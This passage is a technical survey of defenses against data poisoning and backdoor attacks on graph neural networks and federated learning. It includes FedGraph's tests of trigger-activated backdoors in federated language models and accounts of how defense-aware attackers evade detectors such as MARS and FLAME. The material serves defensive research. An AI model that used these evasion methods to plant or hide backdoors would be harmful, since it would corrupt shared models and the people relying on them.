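Deleting suspicious edges can still be worthwhile when some of them are genuine, because a model can often do without those. Jo and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring edges from attacked graphs and trained three kinds of graph neural network on the rest, two of them designed to resist attacks. Accuracy improved consistently, and was up to 12.4% better than with the best of four competing filters that each removed the same number of edges. However, the experiment used graphs known to be under attack at a rate of 10%, while a defender normally doesn't know whether there was an attack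 or how many edges to remove.

*Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) scores edges by how strongly they influence a measure of the graph's complexity. On attacked versions of Cora and Pubmed, removing high-scoring edges helped more than removing random ones, and removing low-scoring edges helped least. However, the paper notes that high-scoring edges are not necessarily harmful in a clean graph. The score is therefore useful for choosing which edges to delete once a defender suspects an attack, but a high score alone doesn't prove that one occurred.

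Another option is to train a detector on simulated attacks. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) does this on one graph, where it is known which edges are false, and then transfers the detector to other graphs. The simulated attack is PGD, chosen as representative of attacks that use gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn more generally that researchers often identify a property that separates false edges from genuine ones under a single attack, and that attackers can then avoid edges with that property.

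Detection is also difficult when a graph changes continuously. *LoReTTA* (2025) reports tests of four anomaly detectors for streams of edges after an attack had altered 30% of the training data. No detector achieved both precision (the share of flagged edges that are false) and recall (the share of false edges that are flagged) above 0.7 on any dataset. This result is more discouraging because false alarms should be a smaller problem than usual when so much of the data is altered.

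### Altered features and malicious nodes

An attack that changes only features leaves every degree and clustering coefficient as it was, so those tests can't reveal it. Zügner and colleagues' co-occurrence test for words sometimes can. It corresponds to picking a random word $j$ from the document and then a random word that appears with $j$ anywhere in the original data. The probability of arriving at the added word $i$ is

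$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

$S_u$ is the set of words originally in the document, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ appear together somewhere and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of different words that appear with $j$. The addition passes if this probability is more than half its maximum possible value.

Suppose a document contains two words, "neuron", which appears with 10 other words, and "result", which appears with 1,000. The highest possible score is $\frac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.001) = 0.0505$, and the threshold is half that, about 0.025. An added word that appears with "neuron" but not "result" scores 0.05 and passes, while one that appears with "result" but not "neuron" scores 0.0005 and fails, because appearing with a very common word is weak evidence that a word belongs in the document. Removing a word always passes, since it creates no new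 combination.

In Jo and colleagues' comparison on Cora, this test had a ROC-AUC between 0.52 and 0.77, and their learned feature scorer did better in every setting. The test did worst at low attack rates, where it was barely better than guessing against one of the two attacks.

Homophily can reveal changes to features as well as edges, because either can make a node unlike its neighbors. Pan and Chen measured it for four backdoor attacks on four datasets. In all 16 cases, nodes with the attacker's trigger had lower average homophily than clean nodes. One of the attacks, SPEAR, puts its trigger only in the features. An earlier defense, which removes edges at random and checks for unstable predictions, cut the success rate of attacks with structural triggers to below 15%, but SPEAR still succeeded more than 60% of the time against it.

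The gap varied widely between datasets. Under SPEAR, homophily averaged 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for attacked ones on OGB-arxiv, a large citation network, but 0.320 and 0.310 on Flickr, a network of images. Pan and Chen also prove that an effective backdoor lowers the expected homophily of the nodes it affects. But a difference in averages doesn't show which nodes were attacked, and on Flickr the homophily values of the two groups probably overlap almost completely.

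*Feature-Context Consistency* applies the same idea to malicious accounts that join a network. Its model learns how the features of legitimate accounts relate to those of their neighbors, then flags accounts whose neighborhood doesn't fit that pattern. It reverses the sign of the neighbors' values for features on which neighbors tend to differ, so neighbors don't have to be similar in every feature. The method needs only a set of accounts assumed to be legitimate because nobody has reported them for some time, not a clean copy of the graph.

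In tests on phishing accounts in the Ethereum payment network and banned users on Reddit, the detector had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.96 against four simulated attacks. As the data gradually changed, its false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%, while a similar model without information about neighbors flagged 89% to 100% of legitimate accounts. Two of the attacks were fairly easy to detect because the simulation gave the malicious accounts random neighborhood values instead of real neighbors. The paper excludes attacks that alter edges before training.

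### Who can run the checks

Each check requires some part of the graph, and several require a clean version for comparison.

| Check | Edges | Features | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and clustering tests | Yes | No | Original graph |
| Homophily test | Yes | Yes | Original graph |
| Word co-occurrence test | No | Yes | Original features |
| Jo and colleagues' edge scorer | Yes | Yes | None |
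| *Feature-Context Consistency* | Yes | Yes | Accounts assumed legitimate |

A bank that holds its whole payment network can run every check in the table if it has kept a trustworthy earlier copy. In horizontal federated learning, several banks might each hold a separate network and train a shared model. *GraphDLG* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which participants send gradients to the server but keep their graphs, including the features and edges. The server therefore can't run any of the checks. The paper studies how much private data someone could reconstruct from those gradients, but if the server reconstructed the graphs to check them, it would defeat the purpose of keeping them private.

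Each bank can still check its own graph. This helps when the attacker is an outsider, such as a criminal who creates fake transactions at an honest bank. It doesn't help when the bank itself is dishonest, because no one else can inspect the graph it altered. Asking banks to report their degree distributions or homophily scores wouldn't solve this, since a dishonest bank could report the figures from its original graph. *FedLSG* (2026) makes the related point that defenses that prune suspicious edges are difficult to deploy in federated learning because the server can't tell which participants are compromised.

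In vertical federated learning, honest participants may also lack the data for some of these checks. If one company holds records of the payments between a group of customers and another holds the customers' features, the first can test degrees and clustering, and the second can test for unusual combinations of features. Neither can compute homophily alone, because that requires both the payments and the features.

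## Checking model updates from participants

In horizontal federated learning, the server can check only the participants' updates. An update here is the change that local training made to each parameter. Most checks compare each participant's update with the others, so they depend on how many participants are honest and how much the honest participants' updates differ.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and four honest hospitals send the updates (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, 0.1), (1.1, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.0), which average (0.95, 0.15). If a fifth, dishonest hospital sends (5, −4), the average of all five becomes (1.76, −0.68), and the second parameter moves in the wrong direction. If it sends (0.7, −0.1) instead, the average becomes (0.90, 0.10), which is only slightly off.

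### Length and direction

The simplest check uses an update's length, its L2 norm. The honest updates have lengths between 0.80 and 1.14, while (5, −4) has a length of 6.4 and (0.7, −0.1) has a length of 0.71. A server can reject long updates or shorten them to a cap $c$:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

Checks on update size assume that a few dishonest participants need large updates to outweigh everyone else. But an honest participant, such as a hospital, can also send a large update if it trains for longer or has unusual patients.

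FLAME, a common baseline defense, sets the cap at the median length. With (5, −4) among the five updates, the capped average is (0.90, −0.01), much closer to the honest average than with no cap. With (0.7, −0.1) in its place, the median length is 0.91, so the server shortens two honest updates and leaves the dishonest one unchanged. The average is then (0.83, 0.08), which is further from the honest average than with no cap.

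Direction is usually measured by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Compared with the honest average, (5, −4) has a cosine of 0.67, (0.7, −0.1) has 0.96, and the honest updates have about 0.99 or more. But the server doesn't know the honest average. If it uses the average of all five updates instead, (5, −4) dominates and has a cosine of 0.95, while the honest updates have between 0.81 and 0.93. The server can avoid this by scaling every update to length 1 before averaging, or by comparing with a median.

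*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) combines both checks in a system without a central server, where four to six peers judge each update. For each of the model's four layers, a peer compares the update's length with the median length among the other updates it holds. It flags a layer if the ratio is above 2.5 or below 0.1, and rejects the update if it flags at least two layers. It also rejects an update whose cosine with the median update is below −0.1. These thresholds are loose so that peers don't reject honest participants with unusual data. The update (5, −4) would pass the direction test, so only the length test would catch it. If an attacker reverses the sign of every parameter, the lengths stay the same and only the direction test can detect the change.

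Abed and colleagues tested this with 20 participants, four of them dishonest, on medical images divided unevenly among them. The checks rejected 93% of updates with added noise and 91% of reversed ones, but at most 0.3% of honest updates. Against three attacks that use knowledge of the honest updates, they rejected only 7.5%, 5% and 0% of the dishonest ones. The 0% was for "a little is enough" (LIE), which hides a small shift within the ordinary variation among honest updates. LIE updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the peers' median, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so a stricter direction threshold would have removed honest participants first.

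The test gave these attackers every honest update in advance. In the actual protocol, participants must commit to their updates before seeing anyone else's, so the attack would be harder. LIE also did little damage, lowering accuracy from 77.6% to 76.7%.

### Distances, medians and trimmed means

Some rules limit the influence of unusual updates without identifying dishonest participants. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. A trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum picks the one update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbors. With five participants and one assumed to be dishonest, the sum covers each update's two nearest neighbors.

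| Rule | Result with (5, −4) | Result with (0.7, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.76, −0.68) | (0.90, 0.10) |
| Average with lengths capped at the median | (0.90, −0.01) | (0.83, 0.08) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed at each end | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Krum | (0.9, 0.1) or (1.0, 0.2), tied | (0.8, 0.0), (0.9, 0.1) or (1.0, 0.2), tied |

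Every rule limits the damage from (5, −4), but none improves on the plain average against the dishonest update (0.7, −0.1), because it and the honest updates are evenly spaced along a straight line. It is at one end and the honest update (1.1, 0.3) is at the other, so both have the same Krum score, and a rule that excluded one for its distance would have to exclude the other.

These rules assume that honest updates cluster around their average. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that the rules can fail when they don't. ("Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything.) If honest participants send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is 0, but with an odd number of participants the median is always +1 or −1. In a more realistic test, half of a set of handwritten digits belonged to one class, a quarter to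 a second, and so on. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes, although every participant was honest. The same rules could ignore updates from a hospital that treats a rare disease.

Krum had a similar problem in the tests by Abed and colleagues. On unevenly divided data with no attack, its accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 77.6% for plain averaging, because Krum used only one participant's update in each round.

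### When similarity is reassuring and when it is suspicious

Clustering methods sort participants into groups and usually trust the largest. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, first run 5 to 15 "safe rounds" in which they assume that nobody is dishonest. In each, the server computes cosine similarities between the participants' updates to the model's last layer, splits the participants into two clusters and keeps the denser one. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities there. In later rounds, it accepts a participant with similarity score $s_i$ if

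$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

If honest scores follow a bell curve, $z = 2$ rejects about 5% of honest updates per round. Honest updates are more likely to be rejected if they come from a hospital that joined after the safe rounds and has different patients from the others. The risk also rises for every participant if the similarity scores of honest updates change as training progresses.

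In the tests, dishonest participants relabeled all their samples of one class as another. Sameera and colleagues measured the share of that class the shared model still classified correctly. On network traffic data, with five attack-free rounds and 5% of participants dishonest, the share was 79.5% with GShield and between 14.6% and 36.2% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. With 25% dishonest, it was 76.8% with GShield and at most 0.2% with the others. GShield's advantage was much smaller on images of clothing, where it reached 92.3% and the others 80.5% to 88.8%. More attack-free rounds didn't reliably help, since the 76.8% fell to 62.3% with 15 rounds. The comparison favors GShield somewhat, because only GShield used the attack-free rounds to learn what normal updates look like.

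Other defenses treat close similarity between updates as a warning sign. Dishonest participants who plant the same backdoor train toward the same goal, so their updates may resemble each other more than honest ones do. FoolsGold, an early defense based on this idea, gives less weight to participants whose updates are very similar. It could wrongly penalize two honest hospitals with nearly identical patient data.

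*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that ten participants train together. The server builds a graph of the participants, linking two if their updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then calculates three numbers for each participant: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the graph. The server runs a clustering algorithm to look for a group of more than half the participants with similar numbers, and ignores everyone outside it.

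Two examples show why this can work better than looking at similarity alone. In the first, the four dishonest participants were linked only to each other, and the six honest ones had no links. In the second, the six honest participants were all linked to each other, giving them five links each, while the dishonest ones had three. The honest updates were very different from each other in the first example and very similar in the second, but in both, the honest participants all had the same number of links and formed the majority.

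FedGraph and FLAME were tested with four dishonest participants on five attacks that make a model give insulting answers when a trigger appears. On average, FedGraph detected 95.5% of dishonest updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones, while FLAME detected 19% and rejected about half of the honest ones. In another task, the trigger was supposed to reverse the model's judgment of a film review, and the attack success rate with FedGraph stayed between 29% and 50%. But the wrong answers were about as common without the trigger, so most of them were probably the model's ordinary mistakes.

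An attacker who knows about FedGraph could use fewer participants, so that fewer updates resemble each other. The table shows averages over the same five attacks, and its last row comes from the main experiments.

| Dishonest participants (of 10) | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FedGraph | Dishonest updates detected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.4% | 32.0% | 11.6% |
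| 2 | 15.9% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 37.9% | 6.8% | 64.7% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 2.3% |

A single dishonest participant usually escaped detection, but its attack rarely worked even without a defense. Poisoning fewer samples also made attacks slightly harder to detect but much less effective. When dishonest participants poisoned 20% of their samples instead of 80%, detection fell from 94% to 86.5%, while attack success under plain averaging fell from 74.8% to 28.3%. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that attackers have to trade effectiveness against stealth, but one of their results is an exception. With three dishonest participants, an attack triggered by the text "Current year: 2024" went undetected 83% of the time and succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more often than with no defense.

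It's also unclear how well the results apply to models that work normally. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, was 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with plain averaging, FLAME and a third defense. Even 353 is very high for models of this size.

### Looking for the backdoor itself

Attackers can also adjust their updates so that length, distance and similarity all look normal. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) examined one such attack, 3DFed, in *MARS*. Some of its backdoored updates were shorter than honest ones. The backdoored updates had a cosine similarity of about −0.08 with each other, while one pair of honest participants had 0.77 and another had −0.54. A server would have wrongly flagged the first honest pair if it checked for suspicious similarity, and the second if it checked for outliers. The FedGraph experiments didn't include attacks that deliberately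 make dishonest updates dissimilar.

MARS therefore looks for neurons (the model's small computing units) that react strongly to small changes in their input. A backdoor might need such neurons because a small trigger has to change the model's output a great deal. The server can calculate an upper limit on each neuron's reaction from the model's parameters, without any data or knowledge of the trigger. It keeps the highest 5% of these values in each layer, since only a few neurons are likely to be involved in the backdoor.

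The strongest neurons may be in different places in different models, so the server compares the values regardless of their order. For two lists of equal length, it can sort both and average the differences. Wan and colleagues give the example of two backdoored models with values (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and an honest one with (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Sorting gives a distance of 0.4 between the backdoored models and at least 2.0 between either of them and the honest one. Ordinary straight-line distance would place the first backdoored model closer to the honest model than to the other backdoored one. The server then splits the participants into two clusters and keeps the one with lower values. If the clusters are very close, it keeps both, so a round without an attack normally excludes nobody. An honest participant whose model has unusually sensitive neurons could still end up in the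 wrong cluster.

In tests with 20 participants per round, four of them dishonest, MARS detected every backdoored update from three attacks on three image datasets. It rejected 3.6% of honest updates in one setting and none in the others. Against 3DFed on CIFAR-10, it kept attack success at 9.9%. The rate is about the same with no attackers, because one of the ten classes is the target. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, detected none of the backdoored updates in that test and rejected 25% of the honest ones.

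Wan and colleagues then tested MARS against attackers who knew about the defense. These attackers added a penalty during training that kept the reactions of their models' neurons small. With a strong enough penalty, the attackers' values fell below those of honest participants, and MARS kept the wrong cluster. It accepted every dishonest update and rejected at least 97.5% of honest ones, and attack success reached 100%. The two clusters were still easy to tell apart, so choosing the larger one fixed the problem. But this fix assumes that most participants are honest, an assumption the original version was designed to avoid. That version had worked with up to 95% of participants dishonest, though only against attackers who didn't use the penalty.

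### Accuracy on held-out data

A server or peer with some trusted data can apply an update, measure the accuracy of the resulting model, and reject the update if accuracy falls too far:

$$\text{accuracy}(w + \Delta_i) < \text{accuracy}(w) - t$$

This accuracy test doesn't require an honest majority, but it assumes that the test data resemble every participant's data. An update from an honest hospital with different patients can lower accuracy on someone else's test set while improving the model overall. Like other accuracy tests, it also tends to miss backdoors.

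Abed and colleagues compared PoCQ, their system of geometric checks, with VBFL and LBFL, in which peers retrain each update and test it on private data. With unevenly divided data and no attack, PoCQ rejected 0.5% of honest updates, VBFL 10.4% and LBFL 80.8%, even though they had set VBFL and LBFL to the most lenient settings at which each still trained. Checking updates took 0.125 seconds per round with PoCQ and 1.53 seconds with VBFL.

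Retraining can also hide an attack. When the data were evenly divided, VBFL rejected none of the updates with added noise, because one more training pass over representative data repaired the damage before the peer measured accuracy. However, VBFL detected 25% of the updates from one of the informed attacks on unevenly divided data, while PoCQ detected 5%.

The server can also compute a reference update from trusted data. In FLTrust, it trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to participants' updates that point in a similar direction to its own. Attackers can't shift this reference through their updates, but the method again favors participants whose data resemble the server's.

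### Small shifts over many rounds

The update (0.7, −0.1) moves the average by only 0.07 in one round. If the dishonest hospital sent it in 100 rounds and the honest updates stayed the same, the total shift would be about 7. Normally the honest updates change, because the honest hospitals train from the shifted model and their updates push it back. The model settles where this correction cancels the dishonest shift. If the loss is nearly flat around the best model, the correction is weak and the model can settle far from the best one.

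Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound. It covers any method that doesn't keep track of which participant sent which update in earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. If a share $\delta$ of many participants is dishonest, there are training problems on which the final error is at least of order

$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in honest updates that comes from each participant training on a random batch of its data, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward. More training rounds don't remove this error. The bound holds even if all honest participants have the same kind of data.

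Their remedy is momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t$$

Averaging updates over time with $\beta = 0.9$ eventually reduces the standard deviation of honest updates to 23% of its original value, if the noise is independent. A constant dishonest shift does not shrink, so it becomes easier to detect against the reduced noise. Honest participants whose data differ permanently from the rest don't benefit, because averaging leaves their difference in place.

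Momentum works only if the dishonest participants stay the same. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes a test in which three participants took turns being dishonest. Each participant's running average contained traces of the attack, and the model drifted toward worse solutions, with stronger attacks making it drift further. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. This stops an attacker from returning under new names, but the attacker could still compromise a different hospital each week.

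Reputation scores are another way to use history. In PoCQ, a participant starts with a reputation of 0.5. After each round, the system multiplies the reputation by 0.9, then adds 0.1 if it accepted the update or subtracts 0.1 if it rejected it. Three rejections in a row lower a new participant's reputation to 0.35, 0.215 and then 0.094. Falling below 0.1 leads to a five-round suspension. Further suspensions last longer, but the system never expels anyone permanently on statistical evidence alone. Across tests with five attacks, it suspended 8 of 20 dishonest participants and 4 of 80 honest ones, while VBFL excluded 12 dishonest participants and 25 honest ones. None of these scores can penalize an attacker whose updates pass every round.

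### Why differences among honest participants set a floor

Suppose the server receives the five updates including (0.7, −0.1) and knows that exactly one participant is dishonest. If that participant sent (0.7, −0.1), the average of the honest updates is (0.95, 0.15). If that participant sent (1.1, 0.3), the honest average is (0.85, 0.05). The server receives the same five updates in both cases, and the two averages are 0.14 apart, so any estimate it chooses will be at least 0.07 from the correct answer in one of them. The plain average, (0.90, 0.10), is halfway between the two, so no rule can have a smaller worst-case error across these two cases.

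Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use a general measure of how well a rule $A$ performs. It is the smallest $\kappa$ for which

$$\|A(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_H\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|x_i - \bar{x}_H\|^2$$

always holds, where $H$ is the set of honest participants and $\bar{x}_H$ is their average. In words, the squared error may be at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates. With $b$ dishonest participants among $n$, no rule can achieve a $\kappa$ below $b/(n-2b)$.

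An example with five participants, one sending 1 and four sending 0, shows where this limit comes from. If the four are honest, their updates have no spread, so the rule must output exactly 0. But the participant who sent 1 may be honest and one of the others dishonest. The honest updates are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 1/4 and a spread of 3/16. The output of 0 has a squared error of 1/16, which is a third of the spread, so $\kappa$ must be at least 1/3. This equals $b/(n-2b)$ for $b = 1$ and $n = 5$.

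Over a whole training run, the floor depends on how much honest participants differ. Researchers describe this with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. The spread of the honest gradients may be at most $G^2$ plus $B^2$ times the squared length of their average. At the best shared model the average is zero, so $G^2$ limits the disagreement that remains there. The first lower bound of this kind, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), covered only $B = 0$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that this excludes even simple tasks such as fitting a straight line. They prove that with $b$ dishonest participants, the final loss must exceed the best possible value by at least

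$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)\,b}\cdot G^2$$

in the worst case, and that no guarantee is possible once the dishonest share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. With $B = 0$ this is the familiar half, but with $B = 1$ it is only a third.

For 21 hospitals and $B = 1$, the middle factor is 0.13 with two dishonest hospitals and 2 with six. With seven, the error can be arbitrarily large, even though the other 14 are honest. Ruan and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the error, of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, for a class of aggregation rules, with a similar term for random noise. Momentum removes the noise term but not the $G^2$ term.

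These bounds describe the worst attack on the worst problem within the stated limits, so a defense can do better against particular attacks. MARS did so when 95% of participants were dishonest, because it relies on an assumption about how backdoors work. The bounds also assume that the server has only the updates. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods that give the server trusted data as well, because clean data are often unavailable.

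### Checking updates the server can't read

Under secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the five hospitals' updates, which is (8.8, −3.4) or (4.5, 0.5). A check on the server might flag the first sum as unusual, but it couldn't identify the hospital responsible.

Running the checks on encrypted numbers is possible but takes a lot of computation. Common encryption methods can add encrypted numbers quickly, but calculating a length or cosine requires multiplying them, which is much slower. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain why medians and clustering are even harder. Sorting depends on comparisons, and a program that chose its next step based on the result of each comparison would reveal something about the encrypted values, so it has to do the work for every possible result.

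Letting participants report the lengths of their own updates is a shortcut, but dishonest participants can report false lengths, as Qin, Yang and Tang (2025) point out in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*. The paper proposes using two servers that don't share information with each other. One combines the updates. The other computes a reference from a small trusted dataset, as in FLTrust, and learns only each update's length and its cosine with that reference.

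To reduce the cost, the servers first compress each update with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. The number of values needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the size of the model:

$$k \ge \frac{4 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

About 1,320 values are enough to keep a squared distance within 10% of its true value ($\epsilon = 0.1$) with 99% probability ($\delta = 0.01$), even for a model with millions of parameters. Compression reduced the computation by a factor of 25 to 35. The servers use the compressed updates only for the checks and average the full ones, so compression doesn't make the model less precise. Qin and colleagues report that the defense worked with up to 40% of participants dishonest.

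*DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids heavy encryption by splitting each update between two servers. A value of 0.7 might become 0.3 and 0.4, and a random mask of 9 turns these into 9.3 and −8.6. Neither number reveals the value alone, but they add up to 0.7. The first server subtracts the average from its shares and sends the results to the second, which does the same with its own shares and adds the two. The masks cancel, leaving the second server with each update's difference from the average. It checks these differences for unusual directions and patterns and builds trust scores over the rounds. However, the differences reveal more about the updates than a length and a cosine would. In both designs, the privacy protection fails if the two servers cooperate.

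Participants may also distrust the server that checks their updates, since it could exclude a rival and claim the defense required it. In the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server publishes a cryptographic proof that it computed the cosines correctly, applied the agreed threshold and averaged the remaining updates. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the updates or who was excluded, but the server still sees every update in plain form. Average accuracy loss under attack was below 4%. Because exclusions are secret, attackers also get less feedback on how close they are to the threshold, but they still receive the shared model each round and can look for traces of their update in it.

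## Checking embeddings from participants who hold different features

In vertical federated learning, the insurer can inspect only its partners' embeddings, so it can't count how many features or edges someone altered. It also can't compare partners with each other the way a server compares hospitals' updates, because one partner's embeddings summarize health records and another's summarize activity data.

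### From an edit to an embedding

Suppose the wearable maker's embedding is a single number, computed from three activity features:

$$e = 4x_1 + x_2 + x_3$$

Raising $x_1$ by 0.5 raises $e$ by 2, which is four standard deviations if $e$ normally varies between clients with a standard deviation of 0.5. Raising $x_2$ by 0.5 and lowering $x_3$ by 0.5 leaves $e$ unchanged, so the insurer can't detect those two edits. The wearable maker could also send the genuine embedding of a different client. Every feature behind it might then differ from the true record, but the embedding would look normal. Even a small edit stays hidden only if the resulting embedding looks normal, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how detectable they are.

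A dishonest partner can also alter the embedding directly, without editing any features in its raw data. Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with altering the raw data, using satellite images divided among two to sixteen parties, and attacks on embeddings consistently worked better. They suggest that a trigger in the raw data weakens as it passes through the partner's local model.

The same holds for graphs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* that the label holder can't remove suspicious edges from a partner's graph, which rules out defenses based on pruning. They measure stealth by how much a node's embedding changes when the attacker adds the trigger. Across the attacks they compared, larger changes generally went with higher success, although their own attack succeeded more often than one called VILLAIN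 and changed the embeddings much less. A defender can't compute this measure, because it receives only one version of each embedding. A large change can also produce an embedding that is normal for some other node.

### Size and density

The simplest check looks at the size of an embedding. Zhao and colleagues use the L-infinity norm, here the largest absolute value in the embedding, and compare it with the norms of the same partner's training embeddings:

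$$S = \min\bigl(1,\; 2(1 - F(r))\bigr)$$

$F(r)$ is the share of training embeddings whose norm is at most $r$. An embedding of median size or smaller scores 1, and one larger than 99% of training embeddings scores 0.02. If an insurer flags everything below 0.02, it flags about 1% of clean embeddings. The score does not detect unusually small embeddings or any alteration that leaves the largest value in its normal range.

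Other checks ask whether an embedding lies where embeddings usually lie. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VTarbel*, describe two standard methods. Kernel density estimation adds up how close the new embedding $x$ is to each of $n$ reference embeddings $x_i$. Without constant factors, the density is

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{\|x - x_i\|}{h}\right)$$

The function $K$ falls toward zero as the distance grows, and $h$ sets how quickly. With $K(z) = e^{-z^2}$, $h = 1$ and reference embeddings at 0, 0.5 and 1, a new embedding at 0.5 has a density of 0.85, and one at 3 has 0.007. The insurer flags embeddings with a low density.

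The second method trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an embedding into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The network learns from ordinary embeddings, so it usually rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly. The insurer flags an embedding if the rebuilt version is too far from the original. In the system Tan and colleagues describe, the insurer runs the detector on all partners' embeddings joined together and withholds the prediction if the detector flags them. Tan and colleagues also show that a dishonest partner can often evade both methods.

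### Using the labels

Labels can make these checks more precise. Suppose the activity embeddings of low-risk clients lie around 10 and those of high-risk clients around 0. An embedding of 10 for a high-risk client is ordinary among all clients but very unusual among high-risk ones, so a separate detector for each class would catch it.

The insurer has the labels only during training. At prediction time, it can use the predicted label instead. But if the altered embedding changes the prediction to "low risk", the insurer will apply the detector for low-risk clients, for whom 10 is a normal value.

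During training, the insurer can also look for groups within a class. UBD, the method Chen, Xiang and colleagues propose in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, splits the embeddings of each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It estimates the trigger as the difference between that cluster's average and the average of verified clean embeddings, then adds this difference to clean embeddings from other classes. If many of them move into the class under examination, that class is probably the attacker's target. UBD needs a small set of clean validation data and assumes that the attacker altered only a minority of the class. A partner produces every embedding it sends, so it could alter more than half of a class, and the smaller cluster would then be the clean one.

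Embeddings can also be suspicious because they are too similar. Some attackers replace the whole embedding with a fixed trigger, perhaps with a little noise added. *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) looks for embeddings from one partner that share a label and are almost identical. It gives the largest such group random labels so that the model can't learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. In a test with two partners on CIFAR-10, this step was needed to stop BackSplitVFL, an attack that replaces entire embeddings. The attack succeeded 94.0% of the time without a defense, 84.9% with FILTER minus this step, and 0.2% with all of FILTER.

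The step doesn't help against VILLAIN, which adds a trigger to the genuine embedding. Hu, Chen and Wang plotted one batch of embeddings and found that VILLAIN's were close to clean ones with the same label. For such cases, FILTER trains a second classifier, initially on samples that the first one finds difficult, because models tend to learn backdoors quickly. It then compares the two classifiers' losses on each sample:

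$$\text{score} = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}}}{|\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}|}$$

A clean sample might have losses of 0.1 and 0.2 and a score of 1. A poisoned one might have losses of 0.1 and 2.1 and a score of 0.05, because only the first classifier has learned the trigger. FILTER reduced VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 91.0% to 10.5%, while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.7%. FILTER worked less well when poisoned samples were not especially easy to learn. Against another attack, on handwritten digits, it lowered the success rate only from 45.9% to 27.3%.

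### Consistency between partners

If the wearable maker sends a different client's genuine embedding, it passes any check on size or density. But it may not fit the clinic's embedding for the intended client. For example, a client with severe heart disease is unlikely to run every morning. Only the insurer can compare the two embeddings.

Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, train an autoencoder to predict one participant's embedding from another's. Let $\hat{h}_{j \to i}$ be the prediction of participant $i$'s embedding from participant $j$'s. The error is

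$$s_{j \to i} = \|\hat{h}_{j \to i} - h_i\|$$

If the error exceeds the average training error for participant $i$ by more than 2 or 2.5 standard deviations, it counts as a vote against that participant's embedding. VFLIP flags an embedding if votes against it come from more than half the number of participants, so with four participants, all three of the others must vote against it. VFLIP then discards the flagged embeddings, rebuilds the full set from the rest, and passes the rebuilt set to the final model.

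The method relies on the attacker being unable to change labels. To link the trigger to the target class, the attacker has to put it in training samples that already belong to that class. At prediction time, the attacker adds the trigger to samples from other classes, so it appears with honest participants' embeddings that it never accompanied in training.

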